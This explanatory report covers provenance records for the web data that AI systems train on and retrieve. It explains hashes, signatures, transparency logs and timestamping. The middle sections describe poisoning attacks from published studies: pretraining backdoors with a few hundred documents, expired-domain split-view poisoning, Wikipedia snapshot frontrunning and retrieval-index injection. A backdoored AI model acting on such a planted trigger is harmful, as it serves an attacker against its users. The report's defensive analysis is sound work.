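# Tamper-evident provenance records for the data AI systems train on and retrieve

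## What AI systems read, and the tools for recording where it came from

A provenance record describes where a piece of data came from and what people or programs have done to it since. It is tamper-evident if a check can detect later changes to the data or the record itself. Engineers already run such systems for photographs and for the certificates that identify websites. A newer question is whether the same methods can cover the text and images that artificial intelligence (AI) systems take from the web. This is harder because AI developers mostly did not write that material and do not control the sites that publish it.

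Outside data reaches an AI model through training and retrieval. In training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts a large collection of text well. In retrieval, a program looks up documents while the model is in use and supplies them along with the user's question.

### From a web page to a model

Training on web text begins with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each. Many developers start from someone else's crawl. The Common Crawl Foundation offers its archives for free, and its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris et al. (2026) describe Common Crawl's archives as the standard base of open training datasets, and say the web portions of the training data for the GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM models were also built from them.

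Most of what a crawler saves never reaches a model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that the team extracted plain text from 104 Common Crawl releases, with a cutoff of 31 December 2024, and got 252.6 billion documents. Filtering out spam, adult sites, very short or very long pages and languages other than English cut the number by 84.6 per cent, to 38.8 billion. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion, deleting near-copies left 9.8 billion, and cutting repeated passages from the remaining documents left 9.7 billion. The team drew 3.15 billion web documents from that pool, which supplied 76 per cent of the tokens (word fragments) in the first and largest stage of training.

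This filtering makes the text hard to trace. The model trains on extracted text, which is never byte for byte what the website served. The step that removed repeated passages cut 14 per cent of the remaining text on its own. From each cluster of near-identical documents, the team kept the one with the latest crawl date, so a copy on another site could survive while the original was dropped. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, single out this stage, between raw data and finished training set, as one that current pipelines cannot fully verify.

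Training then fixes the result in the model's weights. If a publisher corrects a page the following week, the model does not change until someone trains it again.

Changes to a source can reach a model's answers much faster through retrieval than through training. A search system finds documents that seem relevant to the question, a program cuts them into passages, and the best passages go into the model's input with the question. If the program fetches live pages, an edit made this morning can affect an answer this afternoon, and a correction takes effect just as fast. If it searches a stored index instead, the answer draws on the documents as they were when last indexed.

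Some of this material comes from licensed archives or a company's own files. But training and retrieval usually start from a web address, which identifies a location without guaranteeing its contents. The owner can rewrite the page, sell the domain or let it lapse. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners, describes one consequence. Datasets such as LAION-2B and COYO-700M are lists of links to material hosted elsewhere, so anyone who buys an expired domain that they link to can control what later users download from it. A Common Crawl archive is safer from this because it stores the pages, but each copy is only what the site served to the crawler that day.

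### Hashes, signatures and certificates

The basic tool for detecting a change is the hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint that a program computes from data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello", which differs by a single byte, begins 185f8db3. Under the standard for such functions from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, it must be computationally infeasible to find a message that matches a given hash, or to find two different messages with the same hash.

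In practice, a publisher posts a file's hash beside the file, and the user's computer recomputes it after the download. *Hashes, passwords, and MACs*, a programming tutorial, shows this check on a file named app.zip. The command prints "OK" for the original file and "FAILED" after one byte is changed. Hashing is already routine at web scale. *CuraWeb* (2026), a training dataset that also comes from Common Crawl, used SHA-256 hashes to find duplicates among 184.9 billion documents and kept 41.4 billion unique ones. But when a developer makes a list of hashes for internal use, outsiders can't use it until the developer publishes it.

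The lecture notes *Authenticating Messages with Shared Secrets* (Krzyzanowski, 2026) point out that computing a hash requires no secret, so an attacker who can replace a file can also replace the hash next to it. One remedy is a secret key that sender and receiver share. The sender computes a tag from the file and the key, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check it. This works between two partners, but either could have produced the tag, so it proves nothing to an outsider. If every pair in a group of *n* parties needs its own key, the group needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys, or 499,500 for a thousand parties.

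An encrypted web connection, shown by the padlock in a browser, does not solve the problem either, because it protects each chunk of data with a tag of this shared-key type. The crawler can be confident that the page came from the site and arrived intact, but it holds the same key as the site and could have made the tags itself. The tags therefore cannot prove the page's origin to a developer who uses it a year later.

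A digital signature removes the need for a shared secret. The publisher holds a private key and gives out a matching public key. To sign a page, the publisher hashes it and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then hash their own copy and check the signature against it. If one byte differs, the hash differs and the check fails. Balan and colleagues explain that, by the usual standard of security, an attacker who has collected many signed messages should still find it infeasible to forge a signature on a new one. According to NIST's glossary entry for *digital signature*, a properly built scheme authenticates the origin of the data, protects its integrity, and prevents the signer from plausibly denying the signature later.

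A signature protects only the bytes it was computed from. In Krzyzanowski's example, a software update's tag covers the file but not the version number, so an attacker can present an intact file under a false description. A signature that covered a web page's text but not its address and date would have the same weakness.

A certificate shows whose key it is by tying a public key to a named owner in a signed document. Under the definitions in NIST's *certificate*, it identifies the issuer and the owner, contains the key and states how long the certificate is valid. The issuer is a certificate authority, which NIST's *Certificate Authority (CA)* defines as a trusted entity that issues and revokes certificates. Browsers accept certificates from a limited set of authorities, and this arrangement of certificates, authorities and browser rules is called the web PKI (public key infrastructure).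 With certificates, a user does not have to know every publisher's key but must rely on the authorities to check who is asking for a certificate.

### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

These tools are tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, meaning they can reveal a change but can't prevent one. An intruder who breaks into a server can overwrite a signed page as easily as an unsigned one, but the new page will fail the check, provided someone runs it with a trustworthy hash or key.

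People who write about blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep jointly, often blur the line between detecting tampering and preventing it. NIST's draft overview of the technology described blockchains as "immutable", which the final version (NIST, 2019) replaced with "tamper evident and tamper resistant". NIST's definition of *blockchain* separates the two properties. Each block contains a cryptographic link to the one before, which exposes any change. Each new block also makes the older ones harder to modify, and this resistance comes in degrees.

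### Five claims that need different evidence

Suppose a health agency publishes a web page that gives a drug's dose, and a developer collects the page. Someone who calls that page "verified" could mean any of five things.

The most modest claim is that the bytes are unchanged. To establish this, the developer compares the page's hash today with an earlier hash. The comparison detects only changes made after the developer took the first hash, so if an intruder had already edited the dose by then, the edited page will pass every later check.

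Someone may instead mean that the agency signed the page. Supporting that claim takes a signature and a certificate that connects the signing key to the agency. Strictly, this evidence shows only that someone with access to the agency's private key signed those bytes, which could include someone who stole the key.

The agency's signature alone cannot prove that the page existed by a certain date, because a signer can write any date into a document before signing it. Balan and colleagues describe the general remedy, a cryptographic commitment, in which a party publishes a value that fixes the content without revealing it and later shows that the content matches. A timestamp from an outside service applies the same idea to a hash. It shows that the page existed by the date of the timestamp, though the page may be far older.

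Neither a signature nor a list of hashes proves that everyone sees the same record. The agency could sign two versions of the page and show one to the crawler and the other to an auditor, and both signatures would be valid. Whoever keeps a list of hashes could also show different people different versions of the list. Ruling this out requires a transparency log, which is a public append-only list that lets outsiders detect whether its operator has altered or removed an entry. Those outsiders also have to compare what the operator shows each of them.

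Last, someone may mean that the page is true. If a clerk at the agency typed 50 milligrams instead of 5, and the agency then signed, dated and logged the page, it would still pass every check described so far.

The table compares the tools against these claims. It includes content credentials, which are signed provenance metadata for media and documents under the C2PA industry standard.

| Tool | Bytes unchanged | Signed by this party | Existed by this date | Everyone sees the same record | Content is true |
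|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash from a trusted source | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Digital signature | Yes | Only if the checker knows whose key it is | No, only the signer's word | No | No |
| Certificate | No | Yes, together with a signature | No | No | No |
| Timestamp from an outside service | Yes, for the data behind the stamped hash | No | Yes | No | No |
| Content credentials | Yes | Yes | Only with an outside timestamp | No | No |
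| Transparency log | Yes, if the entry contains a hash | Only if the entry contains a signature | Yes, if outsiders saw the log on that date | Yes, if outsiders compare copies | No |

The last column has no "yes" in it, and better cryptography won't change that. A record of origin can still help people judge truth indirectly. For example, a developer who finds one planted page can look up who signed it and remove everything else from the same source.

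### What governments have recommended

The *AI Data Security* sheet, issued in May 2025, recommends most of these tools for AI data. The US National Security Agency issued it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

They wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily operations, and they name defence contractors, owners of national security systems, US federal civilian agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) labels its edition for government, large organisations and infrastructure. Web publishers are not the intended readers. Some passages offer advice to dataset curators and builders of large models, but it is not binding.

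The agencies advise curators to attach a hash to every piece of raw data that a dataset refers to, and users to recompute it on download and discard any data whose hash doesn't match. The dataset's owner should sign the original, and anyone who revises it should sign the revision, using signature schemes that can withstand quantum computers. The agencies recommend content credentials for tracking the origin of media and other data, but warn that such metadata alone cannot show whether content is true. They also want a signed provenance database with an append-only ledger of changes. Developers should check the database's certificate before a training run and abort the run if the check fails.

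The agencies call the ledger "immutable", a word NIST had dropped. They expect a more modest benefit than the word implies, which is that no single party can manipulate the data undetected. They also concede that an organisation may need to delete old material from its database, which is hard to reconcile with a ledger that only grows.

Crawled web pages, which made up three quarters of Olmo 3's main training mix, pose the more serious difficulty. A hash check needs a first version that someone has reviewed and approved. The agencies note that a crawled page has no such version, and an honest update can change a page as much as an attack would. They suggest relying on agreement between sources instead. For example, a developer might accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to corrupt a large number of them. They recommend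 that organisations without the resources for careful vetting avoid web-crawled datasets until "some sort of trust infrastructure" exists.

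## Decide which kinds of tampering the record must reveal

The agencies' warning about web-crawled datasets reflects the danger of poisoning, in which an attacker plants material so that a model trained on it, or a system that retrieves it, behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker can plant it on the original site, swap it in after a dataset's curator has checked a page, or add it just before someone archives the page. The attacker can also tamper with the data later, in the developer's storage or in the index that a chatbot searches. A record that exposes a change at one of these points may miss a change at another. For example, a hash can't reveal a change made before someone computed it.

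### How little poisoned data is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of documents an attacker needs to poison a model stays nearly constant as the training dataset grows. Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, which would make the largest datasets the hardest to poison. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour (here, producing gibberish) that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

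The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

The team chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor.

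In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more dangerous behaviour would survive later training on clean data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that type commands into a computer. With 0.1 per cent of the original text poisoned, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of test prompts, and the smallest did so on 13.1 per cent. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a routine evaluation would have missed the backdoor.

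But 0.1 per cent of that text came to roughly 500,000 documents. In a further test with a less effective trigger, Hu and colleagues cut the number of documents to 2,500, and the success rate fell from 20 per cent of prompts to 1.4 per cent. The 1.4 per cent figure comes from a single training run. The figure of 250 documents is therefore a threshold for one simple behaviour, and neither study shows that so few documents can plant a complicated one.

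Even 500,000 documents is a small number beside the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's main mix. If trustworthy provenance records covered 99 per cent of that mix, 31.5 million documents would still lack one, more than enough for any of these attacks. Partial coverage can help a developer decide where to screen most carefully, but it offers little protection if the developer trains on the uncovered documents anyway.

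### Changes at the source

Many web pages contain text that the site's owner did not write. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a stranger's comment would end up in a training set. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive, then inserted text into stored copies of such pages. Conversion to plain text preserved 71.9 per cent of the insertions, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters built for Dolma 3, the dataset used to train Olmo 3.

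Multiplying the three figures (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives a chance of about 0.13 per cent that an attempt on a random page succeeds. At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the final dataset, which the team considers feasible with automated posting. The real chance may be lower, since some of those comment sections probably require a login. Advertisements also put outsiders' text on a page, but they don't work for this attack because the text that crawlers extract leaves them out.

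The team also trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models picked up the preference, but later training on clean conversations removed much of it. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, and a model ten times larger kept less than 15 per cent. Hu and colleagues saw the opposite trend, with larger models retaining the backdoor better. The first team planted a general preference, while Hu and colleagues planted a response to a trigger. Both worked with models far smaller than today's leading ones, so how poisoning scales to those is still unknown.

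A publisher's signature would not expose a planted comment, because a site that signs its pages automatically would sign the comment along with the article. The record would then attribute a stranger's words to the site. To prevent this, the record would have to identify the author of each part of the page.

A signature is more effective against an intruder who breaks into the site and rewrites the article, provided the publisher keeps the signing key on a separate machine. The developer still has to know that this publisher signs its pages, or an article with its signature removed will look like any other unsigned page.

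### Changes after the curator has looked

When a dataset consists of links, as LAION-400M does, each user downloads the images themselves, perhaps years after the curator saw them. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes the content at a link in the meantime.

The founding study of this attack is *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023). In ten datasets, they counted the images hosted on expired domains that anyone could buy. They could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for 60 dollars, and between 0.02 and 0.79 per cent of the images in each of the ten datasets for 1,000 dollars. The 2024 revision repeats that range in its text, but its table of updated figures runs from about 0.01 to 0.61 per cent.

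Older datasets were more exposed, but new ones were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some of its domains had lapsed by the day of its release. An attacker could have bought control of 0.1 per cent of its images that day for 1,000 dollars.

An expired domain is a risk only if people still download from it. The researchers bought several for each dataset, served no images from them and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. To measure the possible harm, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025 per cent of the total) in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture in 60 per cent of cases.

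They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already done this, and found none. The closest match was a domain whose new owner was using it to show advertisements.

Some curators have since responded, and by the 2024 revision six of the ten datasets came with SHA-256 hashes of their images. The most popular download tool could check these hashes, though this also rejected images that had changed harmlessly. COYO-700M was not among the six. Three large datasets that appeared after the study's first release, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, had no hashes either.

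The hash check depends on an honest curator with secure systems, because an intruder could publish a false list with matching hashes. Carlini and colleagues suggest public logs, modelled on those for web certificates, to detect when a curator's users receive different lists.

### Changes just before a snapshot

A malicious Wikipedia edit can end up in training data even if volunteers remove it within minutes, as they usually do with vandalism. Developers generally use official snapshots of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia makes on the 1st and 20th of each month. If the edit is live when the snapshot program reaches the article, it stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning.

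They could usually predict to within about half an hour when the program would copy a given article, and they found that about 32 per cent of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. From these timings they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia articles in a snapshot.

They made no edits to test this, and the estimate leaves out Wikipedia's limits on how fast people can edit and its blocks on abusive accounts. These would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5 per cent. But the calculation allowed only one attempt per article, and a determined attacker could try again. The same method gave rates from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent for Wikipedias in other languages, with a median of 8.2 per cent. Smaller editions are often easier to target because their snapshots run on a more predictable schedule.

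Hashing or signing the finished snapshot doesn't help, since the malicious edit is part of the official copy, but changing when articles are copied does. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, and editors took an average of 2.5 hours to catch vandalism, just under 90 per cent of articles would be safe (1 − 2.5/24). This assumes that attackers don't keep restoring their edits from new accounts.

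Their more thorough proposal is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Editors catch about 50 per cent of vandalism within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, so the delay would cut the vandalism left in the snapshot by a factor of five. The NSA and its partners recommended both measures in 2025. Neither stops an edit subtle enough for human reviewers to accept, and an attacker can look for articles that few people watch.

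A provenance record could let developers apply a waiting period themselves. Wikipedia already publishes the exact time of every edit, so a developer could take the latest version of each article that had stood unchallenged for a day. This would work for any source with a trustworthy edit history, but most web pages don't have one.

### Changes inside the developer's store

Once the data arrives, the developer has a fixed copy to compare against, which the open web never provides. The NSA and its partners advise signing a dataset on arrival and storing every lasting alteration, such as a cropped image, as a new entry with a note of what changed. If an insider or intruder without access to the signing key later edits a file, the data will no longer match its signature.

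The most sensitive material is often the fine-tuning data, a much smaller collection that developers use to shape a model's behaviour after the main training. *PoisonForge* (2026), a set of poisoning tests, found that ten poisoned examples, or 1 per cent of the fine-tuning set, produced the attacker's behaviour 38.8 per cent of the time on average across 12 models. Scores on standard tests moved by no more than one percentage point. Souly and colleagues found that adding clean examples gave little protection at this stage too, because success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean ones grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

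Outside contractors often supply such data, and Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate them, though there is less research on how hard this would be in practice. If a contractor delivers poisoned examples, a signature the developer adds on arrival will protect them just as it protects the rest. A separate signature from each contributor would not detect the poison either, but it would show whose other work to check once someone finds a bad example.

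### Changes in the retrieval index

An attacker can change a system's answers by adding texts to its retrieval database, without waiting for anyone to train a model. In the *PoisonedRAG* (2024) experiments, researchers added five malicious texts for each target question to a database of 2.68 million clean ones. The system then gave the attacker's chosen answer to those questions 97 per cent of the time.

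A bigger database provides only modest protection, because the model reads just the few passages that best match the question. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested this with samples of Wikipedia. Planted text reached the top ten results for 86.4 per cent of questions in a collection of 100,000 passages, and for 74.2 per cent in a collection of 21 million. The attack's success in changing the final answer fell further, by 18.3 percentage points, perhaps because the model also saw more genuine passages on the subject.

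Screening what the system retrieves may work better. The defence in *RAGuard* (2026) cut measured attack success to zero in every test on Natural Questions, a standard set of search queries. The tests covered false factual claims, on the assumption that the correct document was in the index. They did not cover an attacker who floods the index with irrelevant text to push good documents out of the results.

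Provenance records would help most with a company's internal index. Every document there should have a known contributor, so an unsigned one would stand out if the system checks signatures at lookup. The records would help less with an index of the open web, where a planted page may just be a new page from an unfamiliar site.

### False content with a perfect record

Some people who want to influence AI systems publish their own data instead of tampering with anyone else's. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the Pravda network, a group of 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, had warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's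 false claims in 33 per cent of answers.

A later peer-reviewed audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. Of the 416 answers the researchers collected from four chatbots in April 2025, 5 per cent supported a false claim and 8 per cent cited the network, almost always in reply to narrow questions that reputable outlets had not covered. The researchers attribute the results to this shortage of good sources rather than to successful manipulation, and they criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own test used just 13 prompts. The two explanations are compatible, since a propagandist can choose to write about subjects that nobody else covers.

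This can take little effort, as the reporter Thomas Germain describes in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He posted an article on his personal website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, citing an invented contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the claim. A rival reporter then tried to take the title with her own article and failed. Germain suspects that his version won out because other pages had repeated it, including his BBC article explaining that it was false.

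If Germain had signed, timestamped and logged his page, it would have passed every check, like the health agency's mistyped dose. The record would have been correct, since he wrote the page and nobody had altered it, even though the contest it described did not exist.

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up an eye condition called "bixonimania" and published two blog posts and two unreviewed papers about it in early 2024. By April, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing the condition as real, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched. The papers named a lead author who did not exist, so a careful identity check before issuing a certificate might have prevented anyone from signing in his name.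 But Osmanovic Thunström could still have signed the same papers under her own name.

Signed falsehoods also complicate the agencies' advice to trust what many websites agree on. A program that counts sites can treat 150 copies of a story in the Pravda network as 150 sources. A developer could count them as one if records traced each copy to its original, but a propaganda network has no reason to label its copies honestly.

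The table sets out what a record would have to establish to expose each threat.

| Threat | Claim needed | Tool that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder rewrites a publisher's page | The publisher signed these bytes | Digital signature, with the key kept off the web server |
| A stranger plants text in a page's comments | A named person wrote this part of the page | Separate signatures for each contribution |
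| An address serves new content after the curator's check | The bytes match what the curator saw | Hash published with the dataset |
| A curator gives different users different lists | Everyone sees the same record | Transparency log, if users compare copies |
| Someone edits a page just before a snapshot | This version had stood long enough for review | Dated edit history, combined with a waiting period |
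| An insider or intruder alters stored data | The bytes match what arrived, apart from recorded changes | Signed hashes taken on arrival and an append-only log of changes |
| Someone adds a passage to a retrieval index without permission | An approved contributor supplied this passage | Contributor's signature, checked at lookup |
| An author openly publishes, signs and logs a falsehood | The content is true | **None** |

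## Fingerprint the data and fix its date

Many defences against tampering start with a hash that someone computed before the attack. A curator first has to decide what to hash. A web page takes several forms on its way to a model: the bytes the server sent, the text a program extracted from those bytes, and often a tidied version of that text. Each form gives a different hash, and each hash misses different changes.

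### Raw bytes, extracted text or a tidied form

A hash of the raw bytes detects every change to the file, including many that don't matter. If a page contains a visitor counter or a rotating advertisement, its bytes and hash differ at every visit. Raw hashes therefore work better for checking a stored copy than for checking the live page. They also cover only the file itself, so if the health agency's page displays its dosing table as an image from another address, someone can replace the image without changing the page's hash.

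A hash of the extracted text ignores advertisements and layout, and covers what the model reads. But extraction loses information. Suppose the agency corrects its page by striking through "50 mg" and writing "5 mg" beside it. If the extraction program drops the strike-through, an intruder could remove it from the page, making both doses look valid to a human reader, without changing the text hash. The hash also depends on the program, since a new version may handle menus or tables differently and extract different text from the same page. A text hash is of little use later unless the record names the program and its version.

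A curator can also normalise the text before hashing it, for example by converting it to lower case, collapsing repeated spaces and removing punctuation. The hash then stays the same after trivial reformatting, but also after any other change to what normalisation discards. With punctuation removed, "1.5 mg" and "15 mg" have the same hash. Collapsing spaces can also hide changes to indentation, which affects what code does in some programming languages.

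The safest record holds a hash of the raw bytes, a hash of the extracted text, and the name of the program that extracted it. Anyone with the original bytes can rerun the program and check that it produces the same text.

A dataset's publisher can also hash the wrong thing. Carlini and colleagues describe a release of LAION-5B, a list of five billion image links with captions, that included hashes of the links and captions but not of the images. Users could check those hashes to confirm that nobody had edited the list, but the owner of a linked domain could still swap the image.

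### When honest changes break the match

Strict hashes of web images can stop matching the live files within five years. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues re-downloaded Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million captioned images. They found 2.9 million images still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A developer who discarded every mismatch would have kept a third of the dataset.

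Site owners often re-encode, crop or resize their images, and any of these edits changes the hash. Most of the 1.8 million mismatches were presumably harmless, since the team searched this dataset for signs of an attack and found none. During that search, strict hashes flagged two domains that a looser comparison had passed. Both were false alarms, in which the same owner had let the registration lapse and re-encoded the images.

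A hash is also useless unless the download program checks it. The curators of PubFig and FaceScrub, two older collections of face images, supplied hashes. Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check the hashes.

A fingerprint that tolerates small edits can reduce false alarms. A perceptual hash summarises what an image looks like, for instance by shrinking it and recording the broad pattern of light and dark, so a resized copy gets the same value or a similar one. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes. Carlini and colleagues accept that such hashes would keep more of the harmless images, but conclude that they would not meaningfully prevent poisoning.

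Perceptual hashes are easy to fool because they tolerate small changes. With SHA-256, changing one pixel produces a completely different hash, so an attacker can't tell whether a forgery is getting closer to the target. With a perceptual hash, a small change to the image usually changes the value only slightly. An attacker can start with a poisoned image, adjust it slightly, keep the adjustments that bring its value closer to the original's, and repeat until the two match. Loose fingerprints for text have a similar weakness, because changing a dose from 5 milligrams to 50 leaves nearly every word on the page the same. Perceptual hashes are still useful for finding the provenance record of a picture that has lost it.

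If the curator stores a snapshot and everyone trains on that copy, later changes on the web don't matter and a strict hash should always match. Carlini and colleagues call this the simplest defence but consider it unrealistic for datasets that now consist of links. The images in LAION-5B would fill several hundred terabytes, and publishing copies raises copyright and privacy problems.

A curator could instead keep the snapshot private and publish only the hashes. Outsiders couldn't train on the data, but an auditor with permission could check it. The curator has to save and hash the files when collecting them, because files that weren't saved can't be hashed later. When Carlini and colleagues looked for changes in LAION-400M, the original image files were gone, so the researchers had to compare numerical summaries of the images. By that measure, 175 million of the dataset's roughly 400 million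 images had changed within five months of its release.

### One hash for a billion pages

A list of 32-byte hashes for one billion web pages takes up 32 gigabytes, which is a lot to download to check a single page. The curator could hash the whole list to get one short value, but anyone checking a page would still need the list to recompute it. A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle introduced in his 1979 doctoral thesis, removes the need for the full list by combining the hashes in pairs.

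In a toy version with four pages, A, B, C and D have the hashes 12, 47, 63 and 85. We combine two hashes by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. A and B give 36 + 329 = 365, which becomes 65. C and D give 189 + 595 = 784, which becomes 84. Combining 65 and 84 gives 195 + 588 = 783, so the top value, called the root, is 83.

```
              root 83
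             /       \
         AB 65       CD 84
         /   \       /   \
      A 12  B 47  C 63  D 85
```

The curator publishes the root. Suppose page C is the health agency's dose page, and a developer with a copy wants to know whether it is the version in the published corpus. The curator sends an inclusion proof, which consists of 85, the hash of D, and 65, the combined hash of A and B. The developer hashes the copy of C and gets 63, combines 63 with 85 to get 84, and combines 65 with 84 to get 83. This matches the root, so the page is in the tree. If someone had altered the dose and the page's hash had come out as 64, the same steps would have given 87 and then 4, and the check would have failed.

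Two-digit hashes are easy to forge because an attacker could try different wordings until one matched. SHA-256 has far too many possible values for this to work.

Doubling the number of pages adds one level to the tree and one hash to each proof. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), which explains the method in detail, gives the length of a proof as log₂ *N* hashes for *N* pages. Thirty levels have room for 2³⁰ pages, or about 1.07 billion, so a proof for one page among a billion takes 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. The curator has more to do, because building the tree takes a billion page hashes and 999,999,999 combinations, and storing them all takes about 64 gigabytes. Outsiders check a public log with a similar proof, which shows that a later tree only added to an earlier one.

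Each entry at the bottom of the tree should also cover the page's address and collection date, just as a signature should. If the curator has to delete a page for legal reasons, its hash can stay in the tree, and the proofs for the other pages will still work. An inclusion proof can't show that a page is absent. Showing that requires the whole list or a tree sorted by address.

### Dating the root

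A root does not show when it was computed. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) describes two ways to date a document. To show that the document existed before a certain time, its owner must cause an event that depends on it and that others can observe, such as printing its hash in a newspaper. To show that it was created after a certain time, the owner must include in it something nobody could have predicted, such as that day's headlines.

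Timestamping services show that data existed by a given date. Because the root of the hash tree depends on every page, a single timestamp on the root covers the whole corpus. A curator could also show that the tree was built after a given date by adding a value that no one could have predicted before then, but the pages in the tree could still be much older.

The simplest service is a timestamp authority, which works like a notary with an accurate clock. The curator sends it the root. The authority adds the time, signs the two together, and sends back the result, without ever seeing the pages. Anyone can later recompute the root, check the authority's signature and certificate, and read the time. *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001), usually called RFC 3161, defines the standard format.

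A time-stamping authority gives the most precise date. *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (2003), from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, calls for an accuracy of one second or better. But a dishonest authority, or anyone who steals its signing key, can sign a false date that looks just as precise.

Haber and Stornetta (1991) wanted to make false dates infeasible even if the timestamping service colluded with a customer. In one of their schemes, each timestamp includes a hash that depends on the previous timestamp, so the timestamps form a chain. To add a document with last year's date, the service would have to change every later link, and customers who held those later timestamps would find that theirs no longer matched the chain.

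In their other scheme, the document's hash determines which of the service's customers must sign and date it as witnesses, so the owner can't pick friends.

A chain protects the date only if outsiders keep parts of it. Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* describes a collusion attack on the 1991 proposal. Haber and Stornetta later acknowledged, in the abstract of *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, that such a system's security depends on certain hash values remaining reliably available.

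Bayer and colleagues suggested combining each day's documents in a Merkle tree and printing the root in a newspaper advertisement. Libraries in many places would keep copies on microfilm, and a forger would have to alter all of them. If the service publishes a trustworthy value once every *N* documents, a checker may have to follow *N* links in a chain, but only about log₂ *N* in a tree. But a daily advertisement proves only the day. To establish the exact minute, a checker must trust the service's clock or someone who recorded its announcements at the time. A chain is still better for a laboratory notebook, where the exact order of the entries matters.

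The third method uses a public blockchain in place of the newspaper. On Bitcoin, the best-known blockchain, a curator would follow these steps:

1. Put the root in a transaction and send it to the network. A service can first combine many customers' roots in another Merkle tree, so that they share one transaction and its fee.
2. Wait for one of the computers that maintain the chain, called miners, to include the transaction in a block. This takes about ten minutes if the fee is high enough.
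3. Wait for several more linked blocks, each of which takes miners a large amount of computation to add.
4. Save the hashes that connect the root to the transaction and the transaction to the block.

Anyone with a copy of the chain can check the date by recomputing these hashes and reading the time in the block. To insert a root into a block from 2021, a forger would have to redo the computation for that block and every one since, then persuade the network to accept the result. The checker has to trust that no one controls most of the network's computing power, but doesn't have to trust any one company. Miners set the time in each block, and Bitcoin's rules allow it to run up to two hours ahead, so the date is reliable only to within a few hours. This is much less precise than an authority's date, but precise enough for most datasets.

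A curator can use all three methods with little more effort than one, because each needs only the 32-byte root. A forger would then have to defeat all three to create the same evidence.

### What a date leaves open

A timestamp shows that the data existed by a certain time, but not whether the data is true or who created it, because anyone can have any data timestamped. Someone who copies the health agency's page could have the copy timestamped before the agency does the same with the original.

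A timestamp also doesn't show whether other versions exist. Suppose someone wants to appear to have predicted the winners of ten tennis matches. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of winners. Before the first match, the person writes out all of them and gets each one timestamped, then reveals only the correct one after the last match. Its timestamp is genuine because that prediction did exist beforehand.

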